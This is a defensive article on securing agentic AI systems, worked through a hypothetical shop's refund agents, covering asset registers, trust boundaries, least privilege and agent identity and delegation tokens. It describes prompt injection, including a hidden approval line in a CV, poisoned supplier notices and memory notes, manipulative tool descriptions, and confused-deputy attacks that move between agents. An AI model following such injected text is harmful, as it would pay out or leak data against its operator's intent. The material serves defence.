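# Securing the Assets of Agentic AI Systems: Identities, Tool Metadata, Data, Prompts, Models and Orchestrators

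## The parts of an agentic AI system and how they work together

An agentic AI system connects a language model to software that turns some of the model's text into actions, such as searching a company's documents, changing a customer record or paying out money. Securing such a system means protecting its assets, which are anything in it whose disclosure, alteration or loss would cause harm. Many of these assets, such as passwords and customer records, are also found in any office network. Others have no close counterpart in older software. For example, a tool's description used to be documentation for programmers, but in an agentic system it helps determine what the program does next.

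The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the term "agent" has no settled definition and offers a working one: a system that pursues a goal for its user with the help of external tools. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). More fully, an agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. An agentic system is one or more agents together with their tools, data, credentials and directing software.

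### What separates an agent from a chatbot

Someone who asks a plain chatbot for help with a refund gets a list of steps to carry out: find the order number, open the returns page and fill in the form. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the person in this role as the model's hands. An agent looks up the order, compares the date with the shop's rules and sends the money itself.

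Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, identifies four abilities that distinguish an agent from a bare model. An agent takes in information from its surroundings, keeps state from one turn to the next, plans and carries out several steps, and changes things outside itself through tools or messages to other agents. Chu argues that input and output filters cover a bare model because it only takes in text and returns text. This overstates what filters can do, but they are still less adequate for an agent, which can do harm through a series of individually permitted steps or because of a note it stored weeks earlier. A filter that checks one exchange at a time has little chance of catching either.

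The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, observes that traditional software executes predefined instructions, while agents interpret inputs and select their own actions. A programmer can read a conventional refund program and work out what it might do. This is much harder for an agent, according to *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026), a paper from Perplexity, which runs agents for millions of users. The agent puts its workflow together as it goes, and the same request may not produce the same steps twice.

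### An example: the refund system

An online shop might handle refunds with four agents. One is the orchestrator, which divides a task, assigns the parts and collects the results.

| Agent | Job | Tools | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Reads the customer's message, assigns the work, writes the reply | Calls to the other three agents | Key for calling the other agents |
| Retrieval agent | Finds the rules and product facts that bear on the case | Search over the document collection | Read-only key to the collection |
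| Account agent | Checks who the customer is and what they bought | Order lookup, change of contact details | Token for the customer database |
| Payment agent | Pays the refund | Refund tool on the payment company's server | Payment key |

A credential is a key, certificate or token with which an agent proves its identity or its permission.

All four agents run on the same open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The shop runs a copy on its own servers. Before deploying it, staff fine-tuned the model by continuing its training on several thousand old support conversations, so that its replies would follow the shop's procedures. Each agent also has a system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any user input.

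The document collection holds the returns policy, which staff wrote, as well as manuals and notices from suppliers. Agent memory holds short notes from earlier sessions, for instance that a customer has already sent photographs of the damage. Ordinary code, with no model involved, enforces two rules: a refund cannot exceed what the customer paid, and a staff member must approve any refund over £150 before it goes out.

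### One request through the loop

A customer writes that a £39 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The refund system handles the request in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail the loop used by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the refund system works in much the same way with different tools.

Software first assembles the context, everything the model will receive for this step. In Codex, the prompt is a list of items, each with a role that indicates how much weight it should carry. From most to least weight, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The context also includes tool definitions, each giving the tool's name, a description and the parameters the tool accepts. For the shop's orchestrator, the context consists of its system prompt, descriptions of the other three agents, any notes from memory about this customer,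 and the message about the kettle.

The model then produces a plan and a first action. Some systems use a fixed procedure to plan, as Dehghantanha notes in *SoK* (2026) (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey). Here the model plans to find the rule, check the order, and pay if both allow it. At this point the model only outputs text in an agreed format, naming a tool and its arguments. The surrounding software reads that request and runs the tool.

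The orchestrator first calls the retrieval agent, which uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to fetch passages from the document collection and give them to the model with the question. A retriever converts the question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, searches an index for passages with similar numbers, and adds the best matches to the context. The retrieval agent reads them and returns a line or two saying that damaged goods qualify for a full refund within 30 days. Short summaries like this are normal. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent may process tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and return only 1,000 to 2,000. This saves room but makes security harder, because the orchestrator sees the summary but not the page, and cannot take into account who wrote the page unless the retrieval agent passes that on.

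Next the account agent confirms that the customer paid £39 for the kettle nine days ago. The payment agent then has to reach another company's computer, which it does through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. As Anthropic described it in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the owner of a tool or data source runs an MCP server, and the AI application connects to it as a client. The project's maintainers announced a new version in July 2026 on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog and reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main development kits. In that version, each request carries the protocol version, the client's identity, the tool's name and the arguments, and the server keeps no session between requests. Requests over the web also carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway at the edge of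 the shop's network could block a refund call without reading the message body.

Each result goes back into the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model outputs a message for the customer instead of another tool call. Bolin explains that in Codex the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, which saves computation. Anything that enters the context therefore stays there until the software replaces a long conversation with a summary, and the summary may preserve it. Some state also persists after the conversation ends. The refund system writes a note to memory that this customer has had a refund for a kettle, and an agent may read that note months later.

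### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually sort harms by which of these three properties the system has lost. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects standard definitions in its glossary entry for *security*.

Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people and programs with a right to it. The refund system breaches confidentiality if the account agent looks up the wrong order and the reply to the kettle customer contains a stranger's address. Guarding the customer database alone would not prevent this. Li and colleagues point out that sensitive data moves through tool outputs, working files and memory entries, and the address could leak from any of them.

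NIST defines integrity as the accuracy and completeness of assets. In practice, this means that only those entitled to change something have changed it. Suppose an outsider gains access to the returns policy and changes 30 days to 300. The payment agent will then pay refunds the shop does not owe, but nothing will crash and each payment will look routine. Li and colleagues also count it as an integrity failure when an agent does its task badly under someone's influence, such as buying from one vendor when another offers the same quality for less.

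Availability means that authorized users can use the system when they need it. If the payment company's server stops responding, the payment agent keeps retrying while the orchestrator waits. New requests pile up behind the old ones, and soon even a customer who only wants to know the returns deadline gets no reply. Li and colleagues describe such cascades as a particular hazard when an orchestrator splits work among several agents.

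These failures can all happen without an attacker. For example, a job that restarts after a crash may repeat an action it had already completed, so the shop pays for the kettle twice.

### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary lies wherever something passes between parts of a system that deserve different amounts of trust. Adam Shostack, who writes about threat modelling, now prefers "boundary" because some learners got stuck on the meaning of "trust". In *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he observes that people use the word for the conceptual location, the policy that should apply there, and the technical system that enforces the policy. A system can easily have the first two without the third. If the shop had written its rule about the size of refunds only into the payment agent's system prompt, it would have a location and a policy but would be relying on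 the model to comply. Instead, the shop's code compares the refund amount with the order record and rejects anything larger, whatever the model outputs.

Dehghantanha places a critical boundary here, between the model's free-form output and anything that executes it. Dehghantanha describes the model, in classical security terms, as an "untrusted code generator" whose output must be validated by software before it runs, even though the shop chose the model and runs it itself. Dehghantanha also counts the model's weights as part of the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system. These positions are compatible because the shop depends on the weights being the ones it installed, but an intact model can still output a bad request, either through its own error or because somebody else's text steered it. The software can validate the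 request without determining the cause.

Another boundary is where outside text enters the context. Dehghantanha recommends that operators treat web pages, emails and uploaded documents as hostile. For the shop, that means customers' messages and suppliers' notices.

Boundaries can also cover less than a user might expect. Codex has a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network connections a command can reach. According to Bolin, the sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that Codex provides, and tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits.

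Validation cannot catch everything. A £39 refund for a kettle that was never broken passes every check on the amount and the order. So it also matters how much each agent can access. The rule for this is least privilege, which NIST's glossary defines as restricting users, and processes acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. The shop's retrieval agent has no payment key, so no text it reads can make it pay anyone directly.

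It might still do so indirectly, by passing a false summary to the orchestrator, which then instructs the payment agent. Security engineers call the payment agent in that position a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical case close to the shop's. An attacker compromises a scheduling component in a customer-support system. The support agent keeps relying on permission decisions made at start-up, and because little separates it from the other agents, the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

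### Instructions and data in one stream

Computer security depends heavily on keeping code separate from data. In an SQL injection attack, for example, an attacker types a command into a web form, a poorly written program pastes it into a query in SQL (the language programs use to query databases), and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the user's values, so the database engine can never interpret a value as a command.

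*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no built-in distinction between instructions to follow and text to read as information. A model receives the system prompt, the returns policy, the customer's complaint and the tool descriptions as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token. Roles such as "system" and "user" help because developers can train a model to give one more weight than the other. This makes the model more likely to follow the right instructions but doesn't guarantee that it will.

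Li and colleagues conclude that plain-text prompts function as code. If a supplier's notice can influence which tool the shop's agents call, editing the notice is like editing the program. One agent's output also becomes another's input, so some of the text that steers the system is created only while it runs, and nobody can review it beforehand.

Tool descriptions can also change what an agent does. ASD's ACSC warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model along with its results. If the payment company rewrote the description of its refund tool, the payment agent could behave differently even though nobody at the shop had changed anything.

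Prompt injection exploits this by getting the model to follow text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model may comply. The injection is indirect because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only writes something that the system will later read. NIST calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" when it causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

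David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". This argument is based on how models work, not on measurements, and developers have partial defences such as training and marking untrusted text. Still, Dehghantanha also concludes that operators must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The shop should therefore judge the harm from a successful injection by what an attacker could do with the agent's tools. With the payment agent, an attacker could issue refunds of up to £150 each on real orders until someone notices.

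Some attacks bypass the model entirely. Li and colleagues cite CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in the open-source assistant OpenClaw, which connects models to local files and messaging apps. A single click was enough to let an attacker run code on the user's machine. The flaw was in the ordinary software built around the model to make it an agent.

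## Listing the assets and deciding which matter most

The shop cannot protect a supplier's notice or a stored note if nobody has recorded that the refund system uses it. Several public bodies have published lists that a defender can start from. Most of these lists describe ways a system can go wrong, so the defender still has to work out which assets each risk concerns.

### What the public lists cover

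Dehghantanha comes closest to a plain list of assets, with four entries: the sensitive data an agent can read, the credentials it holds, the machines it runs on, and the integrity of its behaviour. Dehghantanha's trusted computing base includes the model's weights, the system prompt, the software that runs tools and checks their inputs, the store that issues secrets, and the pipeline that indexes private documents. Neither list covers agent memory or tool descriptions, although Dehghantanha's table of attacks includes writable memory as a place to plant a backdoor.

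ASD's ACSC and its five partner agencies sort risks into five categories in their May 2026 guidance. Privilege risks come from agents having more access than they need. Design and configuration risks come from choices such as checking permissions only at start-up. Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in a way nobody intended, structural risks cover failures that spread between connected components, and accountability risks cover actions that nobody can trace to a cause. One asset often falls under several categories. The shop's payment key is a privilege risk if it permits more than refunds, and an accountability risk if all four agents share it, because the logs would not show which agent had used it. The agencies spend only one sentence on training data poisoning, so a shop relying only on their guidance could easily overlook its old support conversations.

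The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes two relevant lists of ten risks each. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, introduced the list for agents in December 2025. The list for language-model applications dates from August 2026, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives its order.

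| No. | Agentic applications | Language-model applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent goal hijack | Prompt injection |
| 2 | Tool misuse | Sensitive information disclosure |
| 3 | Identity and privilege abuse | Excessive agency |
| 4 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain risks |
| 5 | Unexpected code execution | Data and model poisoning |
| 6 | Memory and context poisoning | Unbounded consumption |
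| 7 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Misinformation |
| 8 | Cascading failures | Hidden context exposure |
| 9 | Human-agent trust exploitation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| 10 | Rogue agents | Improper output handling |

Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job needs. Unbounded consumption means usage heavy enough to run up costs or slow the service for everyone else. Human-agent trust exploitation is an unusual entry because the weak point is a person, who approves a harmful action after an agent gives a polished explanation. The shop therefore has to count the staff member who approves large refunds among the assets it protects.

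The two lists complement each other. The agentic list has no separate entry for training data, and the language-model list has none for agents' identities or the messages between them. OWASP (2026) maps the agentic list to the language-model list so that readers can use both. The evidence for the agentic entries is uneven. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present all ten as based on real experience, but their announcement names a public incident for only six. It names none for identity abuse, inter-agent communication, cascading failures or human trust.

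Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) starts from what a system can do. Its *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) introduces an addendum to the agency's general guidelines on AI security. The agency suggests mapping an agent's workflow to find where an attacker could get in. This can reveal assets that nobody has listed. For example, following the £39 kettle refund step by step would show the retrieval agent's two-line summary, which exists for a few seconds and determines whether the shop pays.

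During the consultation, the security company CrowdStrike (2025) asked the agency to explicitly tell system owners to identify the layers that coordinate agents and enforce policy, which it called security-critical in their own right. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has an interest in longer lists, but the request was reasonable. The orchestrator also has no entry of its own in either OWASP list or in Dehghantanha's.

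The OWASP lists, the agencies' guidance and Dehghantanha's survey use different headings, but all cover excessive permissions, untrustworthy text that reaches the model, and third-party components.

### What to record about each asset

A register entry needs an owner, a location and a version, as in any inventory of office software. Without a version, staff cannot tell whether the agents are reading the approved returns policy. The entry should also show who can write to the asset, what it can reach, what depends on it, and how to restore it.

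The list of writers has to include people who write indirectly. Customers have no login for agent memory, but the orchestrator stores notes there about what they tell it. If a customer falsely claims to have sent photographs of a broken kettle, that claim may end up in a note, and an agent may treat it as fact in a later session.

A hypothetical case from ASD's ACSC shows why reach matters. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then do everything the agent can, including changing contracts and approving payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action. If the organisation's inventory had listed the tool by itself, the organisation would have rated it low-risk. The entry would have shown the danger only if it also recorded which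 agent used the tool and what that agent could reach.

Here is a register for the refund system, with invented owners and one row for each class of asset. A working register would have a separate entry for each key, prompt and tool.

| Asset class | Owner | Location and version | Who can write to it | What it can reach or affect | What depends on it | How staff restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
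| Credentials | Security lead | Secrets store; issue dates | Two administrators | Payments, customer database, document search, other agents | All four agents | Revoke and reissue |
| Tool definitions | Payments manager | Payment company's server and shop's code; last approved copy | Payment company; developers | Which tool an agent picks, and how it uses it | Every agent that calls tools | Return to the approved copy or disconnect the tool |
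| Document collection | Support manager | Document server; dated snapshot | Support staff; suppliers, through notices | Retrieval agent's summaries | Refund decisions | Restore the snapshot and rebuild the index |
| Agent memory | Support manager | Memory database; daily backup | Orchestrator; customers, through messages | Later sessions | Orchestrator's decisions | Remove bad notes or restore the backup |
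| Fine-tuning data | Data lead | Archive; dataset number | Data team; customers, who wrote half of each conversation | The model's weights | The next fine-tuned model | Restore the archive and retrain |
| System prompts | Lead developer | Code repository; revision number | Three developers | The behaviour of each agent | All four agents | Redeploy the earlier revision |
| Model weights | Data lead | Shop's servers; file fingerprint | Two administrators | Everything the agents output | All four agents | Reload a checked copy |
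| Orchestrator software | Lead developer | Code repository; revision number | Three developers | The other three agents | The whole service | Redeploy the earlier revision |
| Refund checks | Payments manager | Code repository; revision number | Three developers | The size of every refund | The limits on the payment agent | Redeploy the earlier revision |
| Customer and order records | Operations manager | Customer database; hourly backup | Staff; customers, through the account agent | Replies to customers; refund limits | Account agent; refund checks | Restore the backup (leaked data stays leaked) |
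| Logs | Security lead | Separate server; dated files | Logging software only | Nothing directly | Any investigation | Use the second copy |

### Bills of materials, cards and lineage

Much of this information already exists in standard formats. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, the components inside those, and so on. When somebody discovers a flaw in a widely used library, a company with good SBOMs can search them to find which of its systems contain that library. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with 17 partner organisations, sets out the fields every SBOM should have. The new fields include a hash for each component, which is a short fingerprint computed from the component's file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes.

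CISA applies these fields to AI software as well but leaves any additional ones to other documents. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a set of additional fields in May in its voluntary "SBOM for AI". They fall into seven groups: the record itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The model fields include its producer, version, known weaknesses, a hash of its weights, and its lineage, meaning the earlier model from which it was fine-tuned. The fields for the whole system include how data flows between components and which outside services receive it.

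The shop could therefore record the hash of its fine-tuned weights and compare it with the hash of the file on its servers each week. A mismatch would show that the file had changed. This check can't show whether the weights were safe to begin with, and the shop would need a digital signature to prove who produced them.

A bill of materials describes a system at one moment, usually when it is built or released, but an agent may gain a tool later, when an MCP server starts offering one. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* therefore proposes an agent bill of materials, an inventory of tools, models, capabilities and dependencies that changes as the agent does. The inventory extends existing formats, including CycloneDX, an international standard that more than 300 software tools support, according to CycloneDX.

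Model cards and agent cards are also useful sources for a register. In a model card, the developer describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits for human readers. An agent card, part of the Agent2Agent protocol for communication between agents, is a machine-readable file that lists an agent's name, skills, address and login requirements. Other agents may read this file and act on it. Suppliers describe their own products in both kinds of card, so the shop should record the suppliers' claims and separately check what the agent can reach.

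Data lineage is the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. If a supplier's notice turns out to be false, staff can use lineage to find the index entries made from it. If the agents log their sources, staff can also find the memory notes and refunds that resulted. Without lineage, they might have to discard the whole index.

### Finding agents that nobody registered

A register only covers what people have entered. Microsoft's *Review AI agent, model, and app inventory* describes how teams set up agents, models and MCP servers without telling the security staff, a practice it calls shadow AI. Microsoft's dashboard lists the ones it discovers in a single view, showing each one's activity, how sensitive the data is, who uses it and whether its security settings are in order. The dashboard draws on two Microsoft products, a registry of agents and a service that tracks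 how AI applications use data, so an agent that neither product detects is unlikely to appear.

ASD's ACSC recommends regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that the register does not contain. Refusal is stronger because it works even if nobody notices the agent, but it fails if the agent uses a person's login. Suppose someone in the shop's marketing team connects an assistant to the customer database with their own password. The assistant's activity would appear to be the employee's, and no new key would appear. The shop would have to look for indirect signs, such as office computers contacting a model provider, one employee reading thousands of records overnight, or an unfamiliar AI subscription on an expense claim.

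### Ranking the assets

ASD's ACSC suggests classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The shop can rank its assets in a similar way, but likelihood is hard to estimate, as OWASP's 2026 list shows. Prompt injection came first because practitioners ranked it there, but it would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the counts would look the same if injection were simply less common than practitioners think.

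The shop has no incident history at all, so it counts possible writers instead. For secrets, it counts the people and programs that can read them. Each asset gets three scores from 1 to 3, based on the most likely serious harm:

- **Damage:** 1 is wasted staff time, 2 is harm one request at a time, and 3 is harm to many customers at once or losses with no fixed limit.
- **Writers:** 1 is a few named people or programs, 2 is a whole team or another company, and 3 is anyone who can send the shop a message.
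- **Reversal:** 1 means a saved copy or a new key puts things right, 2 means staff must also trace and correct the effects, and 3 means money, data or evidence has gone for good.

The shop sorts its assets by damage, breaking ties by writers and then by reversal. It sorts them once for a trial and again for the period after it. During the trial, the agent can use the payment key only to check whether a refund has gone through, and staff make every payment. After the trial, the payment agent gains write access and pays refunds of up to £150 without approval. Arrows mark the scores that change.

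| Asset | Damage | Writers | Reversal | Place in trial | Place with write access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and order records | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Orchestrator software | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2= |
| Payment key | 1 → 3 | 1 | 1 → 3 | 10= | 2= |
| Refund checks | 1 → 3 | 1 | 1 → 3 | 10= | 2= |
| Agent memory | 2 | 3 | 2 → 3 | 3= | 5= |
| Fine-tuning data | 2 | 3 | 2 → 3 | 3= | 5= |
| Document collection | 2 | 2 | 2 → 3 | 5 | 7= |
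| Tool definitions | 1 → 2 | 2 | 1 → 3 | 8 | 7= |
| System prompts | 2 | 1 | 2 → 3 | 6= | 9= |
| Model weights | 2 | 1 | 2 → 3 | 6= | 9= |
| Logs | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 11 |

The payment key is listed on its own because a credential matters only for what it gives access to. The token for the customer database, for instance, belongs with the customer records.

With write access, the payment key moves from the bottom of the table to joint second. A thief could use the key from another computer, where the shop's code doesn't run, so the £150 rule would not apply unless the payment company also enforced it. The refund checks also move up because they are now the only limit on what a misled agent can pay. Damage becomes harder to reverse for almost every asset, including those nobody has changed. A false note in memory, which during the trial led to a bad draft that a staff member could throw away,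 can now lead to a payment.

These scores are judgements about an invented shop, and the ranking depends as much on the order of sorting as on the scores. Sorting by number of writers first would put agent memory and fine-tuning data straight after the customer records and drop the payment key to joint sixth. That order has some merit, because any customer can try to influence memory, whereas stealing the key requires a break-in. According to Dehghantanha's table of attacks, an injected prompt also typically lasts for one session, while poisoned memory or a poisoned index stays in place. The number of writers is therefore a better guide to where to look for attacks. Sorting by damage first still seems right for deciding where to set the strictest limits, because one stolen key could cost more than a long run of small false refunds.

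### How much to let agents do

The Five Eyes guidance supports caution about moving the shop beyond its trial. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the process may be safer. Until standards and testing methods mature, it recommends prioritising reversibility and containment over efficiency.

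Taken strictly, this advice rules out the refund system even during the trial, because the account agent reads customers' personal details. Yet the same guidance acknowledges that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and for high-stakes actions it recommends human approval as well as agreement among several agents. The agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier work than they advise.

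CSA Singapore's worked examples go further. They include automated client onboarding and fraud detection, which would normally involve sensitive data, and the agency matches the controls to the system's abilities. Supporters of wider use make a similar argument in OWASP's announcement of the 2026 list. Steve Wilson, who founded the list and works for the security company Exabeam, argues that security teams should assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled and should enforce limits on what it can access, decide and do. Michael Bargury of Zenity, another security company, wants firms to limit what a fooled agent can reach before it acts. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* aims to make such limits portable. It defines points at which an agent platform lets outside software apply a safety policy while the agent runs.

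Wilson and Bargury both work for companies that sell security products, and the announcement has no figures on how much loss such limits prevent. They and the agencies agree that models will sometimes be fooled, but disagree about whether limits outside the model are already good enough to allow sensitive work. The answer may depend on the particular limit. The shop's £150 rule, for example, does not limit the number of refunds, so the shop should add a daily limit on the total refunded before giving the payment agent write access.

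## Agent identities, credentials and delegated permission

A daily limit on refunds helps only if the payment company knows whose refunds it is counting. When the payment agent uses one long-lived key, the company's server can verify the key but not who sent the request, so a thief's refunds look like the shop's own. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's identity specialists, describes the same weakness in API keys generally. An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with each request, and anyone who has the string can use it. It usually gives access to a whole service, even when the agent needs only one function.

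### Identification, authentication and authorization

Identification gives an agent a name that no other program has. Authentication checks whether the program using that name is entitled to it. Authorization determines what that program may do. When the payment agent requests the £39 kettle refund, it gives its name and proves it by signing with a private key that no other program holds. The payment company then decides whether to allow this refund.

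An API key combines these checks. If the shop's four agents shared one, staff could not shut out a misbehaving agent without shutting out the other three. ASD's ACSC therefore recommends that every agent have its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Okta, Cloudflare and other companies favoured the same approach in filings to NIST on agent security, along with narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed. Okta and Cloudflare sell identity services, but the government agencies reached the same position.

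Excessive permissions have more than one cause. Beaudet and Rufrano, writing for the Digital Chamber, a blockchain trade group, blame them on treating identity and permission as one thing. But NIST notes that organisations with modern access systems still grant broad roles, often because permissions pile up over the years and nobody removes them.

### Issuing an identity

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing standards could cover each of these steps. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and was written by employees of companies including Amazon's cloud business, Okta and OpenAI. The draft treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs to reach other programs. Many data centres already issue identities to workloads under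 the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, also lists SPIFFE as a candidate for agents, together with SPIRE, the software that implements it.

A program's first credential poses a problem, because a password for fetching the credential would itself need protecting. SPIRE avoids this through attestation, which means checking facts about the program that something other than the program can confirm. For the payment agent, the steps are:

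1. An administrator registers the agent's name and the facts that identify it, such as the machines it may run on and its operating-system account.
2. A SPIRE helper program on the machine proves to the central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for instance with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
3. The payment agent starts and asks the helper for an identity, without giving a password. The helper asks the operating system which program is making the request and compares the answer with the registered facts.
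4. If they match, the server signs a certificate that joins the agent's name to a public key. The matching private key stays on the machine. By default the certificate lasts an hour, and the helper renews it automatically.

The shop's agents all run on the same model and may share most of their code. SPIRE can tell them apart only if they run as separate processes, under different accounts or in different containers. It usually checks facts about the software and the machine, not the text the model reads, so an agent will still get its certificate after somebody has rewritten its system prompt. Kasselman and colleagues allow for further checks at this stage, including on the state of the agent's configuration, and the shop could use one to compare the prompt with the approved version.

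### Obtaining a token and calling a tool

The certificate establishes which program is asking but grants no permission. For that, Kasselman and colleagues use OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read someone's calendar. The payment agent contacts an authorization server, a program that applies the shop's access rules, and authenticates with its certificate. The server returns an access token, often in the form of a signed statement of what the agent may do, with which service and until when. Suppose the shop sets a lifetime of ten minutes, and the payment company has agreed to accept the shop's tokens. (Companies more often run their own authorization servers, in which case the agent trades its token for one from the other company.)

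The model then outputs a request for the refund tool. The surrounding software adds the token and sends the request to the payment company's server, which checks the token's signature, intended recipient, expiry time and permitted actions before running the tool.

Kasselman and colleagues require that the model never receive the token, because injected text could get a model to reveal a credential. The engineer Yaron Sheffer had asked for this rule in a June 2026 review of an earlier version. In *Re*, a reply to that review on an IETF mailing list, Bu (2026) proposes putting keys and signing behind a separate component that can refuse the model's requests. The ability to refuse matters as much as keeping the token secret, because a model that has never seen the token can still request a bad refund, and software that approves every request would attach a valid token to it.

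### Revoking access

To revoke the payment agent's access, staff delete its registration, so that it can no longer renew its certificate or obtain tokens. But if the payment company checks only a token's signature and expiry time, tokens the agent already has will work until they expire, so a one-minute-old token will work for another nine minutes. The company's server could instead check every token with the authorization server, a procedure called introspection. Revocation then takes effect at the next call, but refunds stop whenever the authorization server is down.

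Kasselman and colleagues also recommend the Shared Signals Framework, a standard that lets one system notify others that, for example, an account no longer exists or a token may be compromised. Systems that receive this notice must stop relying on earlier decisions. The order in which staff revoke things after a breach also matters.

Sheffer objected that the draft described how to issue and renew credentials but not how to retire an agent. He added that investigators may need to look up an agent's name long after it is retired. The July 2026 version still lists only issue and renewal as phases. The shop should therefore keep retired agents in its register and never reuse their names.

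### Acting for a customer

So far the payment agent has acted in its own name, but the refund belongs to a customer. An agent can act for a person by impersonation or by delegation. Under impersonation, the agent takes on the person's identity, and other systems cannot distinguish it from the person. This happens whenever employees give an agent their password, which NIST calls a common pattern, or run it on their own computer under their own account. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and has limited permission to act for the person.

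RFC 8693, the IETF's 2020 standard for exchanging OAuth tokens, provides fields for delegation. When a signed-in customer complains about the kettle, the orchestrator could obtain this token for use with the payment agent:

```json
{
  "iss": "shop-authorization-server",
  "sub": "customer-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" },
  "aud": "payment-agent",
  "scope": "refund:check refund:create",
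  "exp": 1796465400
}
```

The "sub" (subject) field identifies the customer, and "act" (actor) identifies the agent acting for them. The "iss" field identifies the issuer, and "aud" (audience) identifies the only recipient that should accept the token. The expiry time, "exp", is given in seconds from the start of 1970 and here corresponds to 10:10 am on 5 December 2026. Without the "act" field, this would be an impersonation token, and the payment agent would see a request from the customer alone. If the customer later denied making the request, the shop could not tell from the token whether an agent had been involved.

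This token should permit refunds only on this customer's orders. The authorization server combines the shop agents' permission to arrange refunds, which the customer lacks, with the customer's rights over their own orders.

### Passing permission to a second agent

The payment agent now has to call the refund tool, but it should not forward the orchestrator's token. Kasselman and colleagues warn against tools forwarding the tokens they receive, because every program that handles a token is another place to steal it, and the same reasoning applies here. Instead, the payment agent sends the token to the authorization server with proof of its own identity and gets a new one:

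```json
{
  "iss": "shop-authorization-server",
  "sub": "customer-4821",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  },
  "aud": "refund-tool",
  "scope": "refund:create",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "refund", "order": "7316", "max_amount": "39.00 GBP" }
  ],
  "exp": 1796465100
}
```

The outer "act" names the current agent, and the inner "act" names the previous one. The customer stays the same, but the permission is now limited to one action on one order, with a £39 limit and an expiry time five minutes earlier. The "authorization_details" field comes from an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which NIST presents as a response to the coarse permissions in older tokens.

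The £39 limit is part of the token, so it applies wherever a thief uses the token, whereas the £150 rule runs only in the shop's code. For the £39 limit to work, the payment company must enforce it and count repeated requests towards it.

Token exchange could return a token with broader permission than the original, because RFC 8693 leaves the new token's contents to the authorization server, which may be badly configured. The IETF draft lets a service exchange an access token for a transaction token, valid for one transaction only, and later exchange that for another access token. Sheffer wrote that transaction tokens have no standard field for scope, so it was unclear how limits on the original token would carry over to the last one. The draft's July version still permits the exchange and does not resolve the question. ASD's ACSC says agents should not start a delegation without approval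 unless the permission has an expiry time and the system records the chain of grants.

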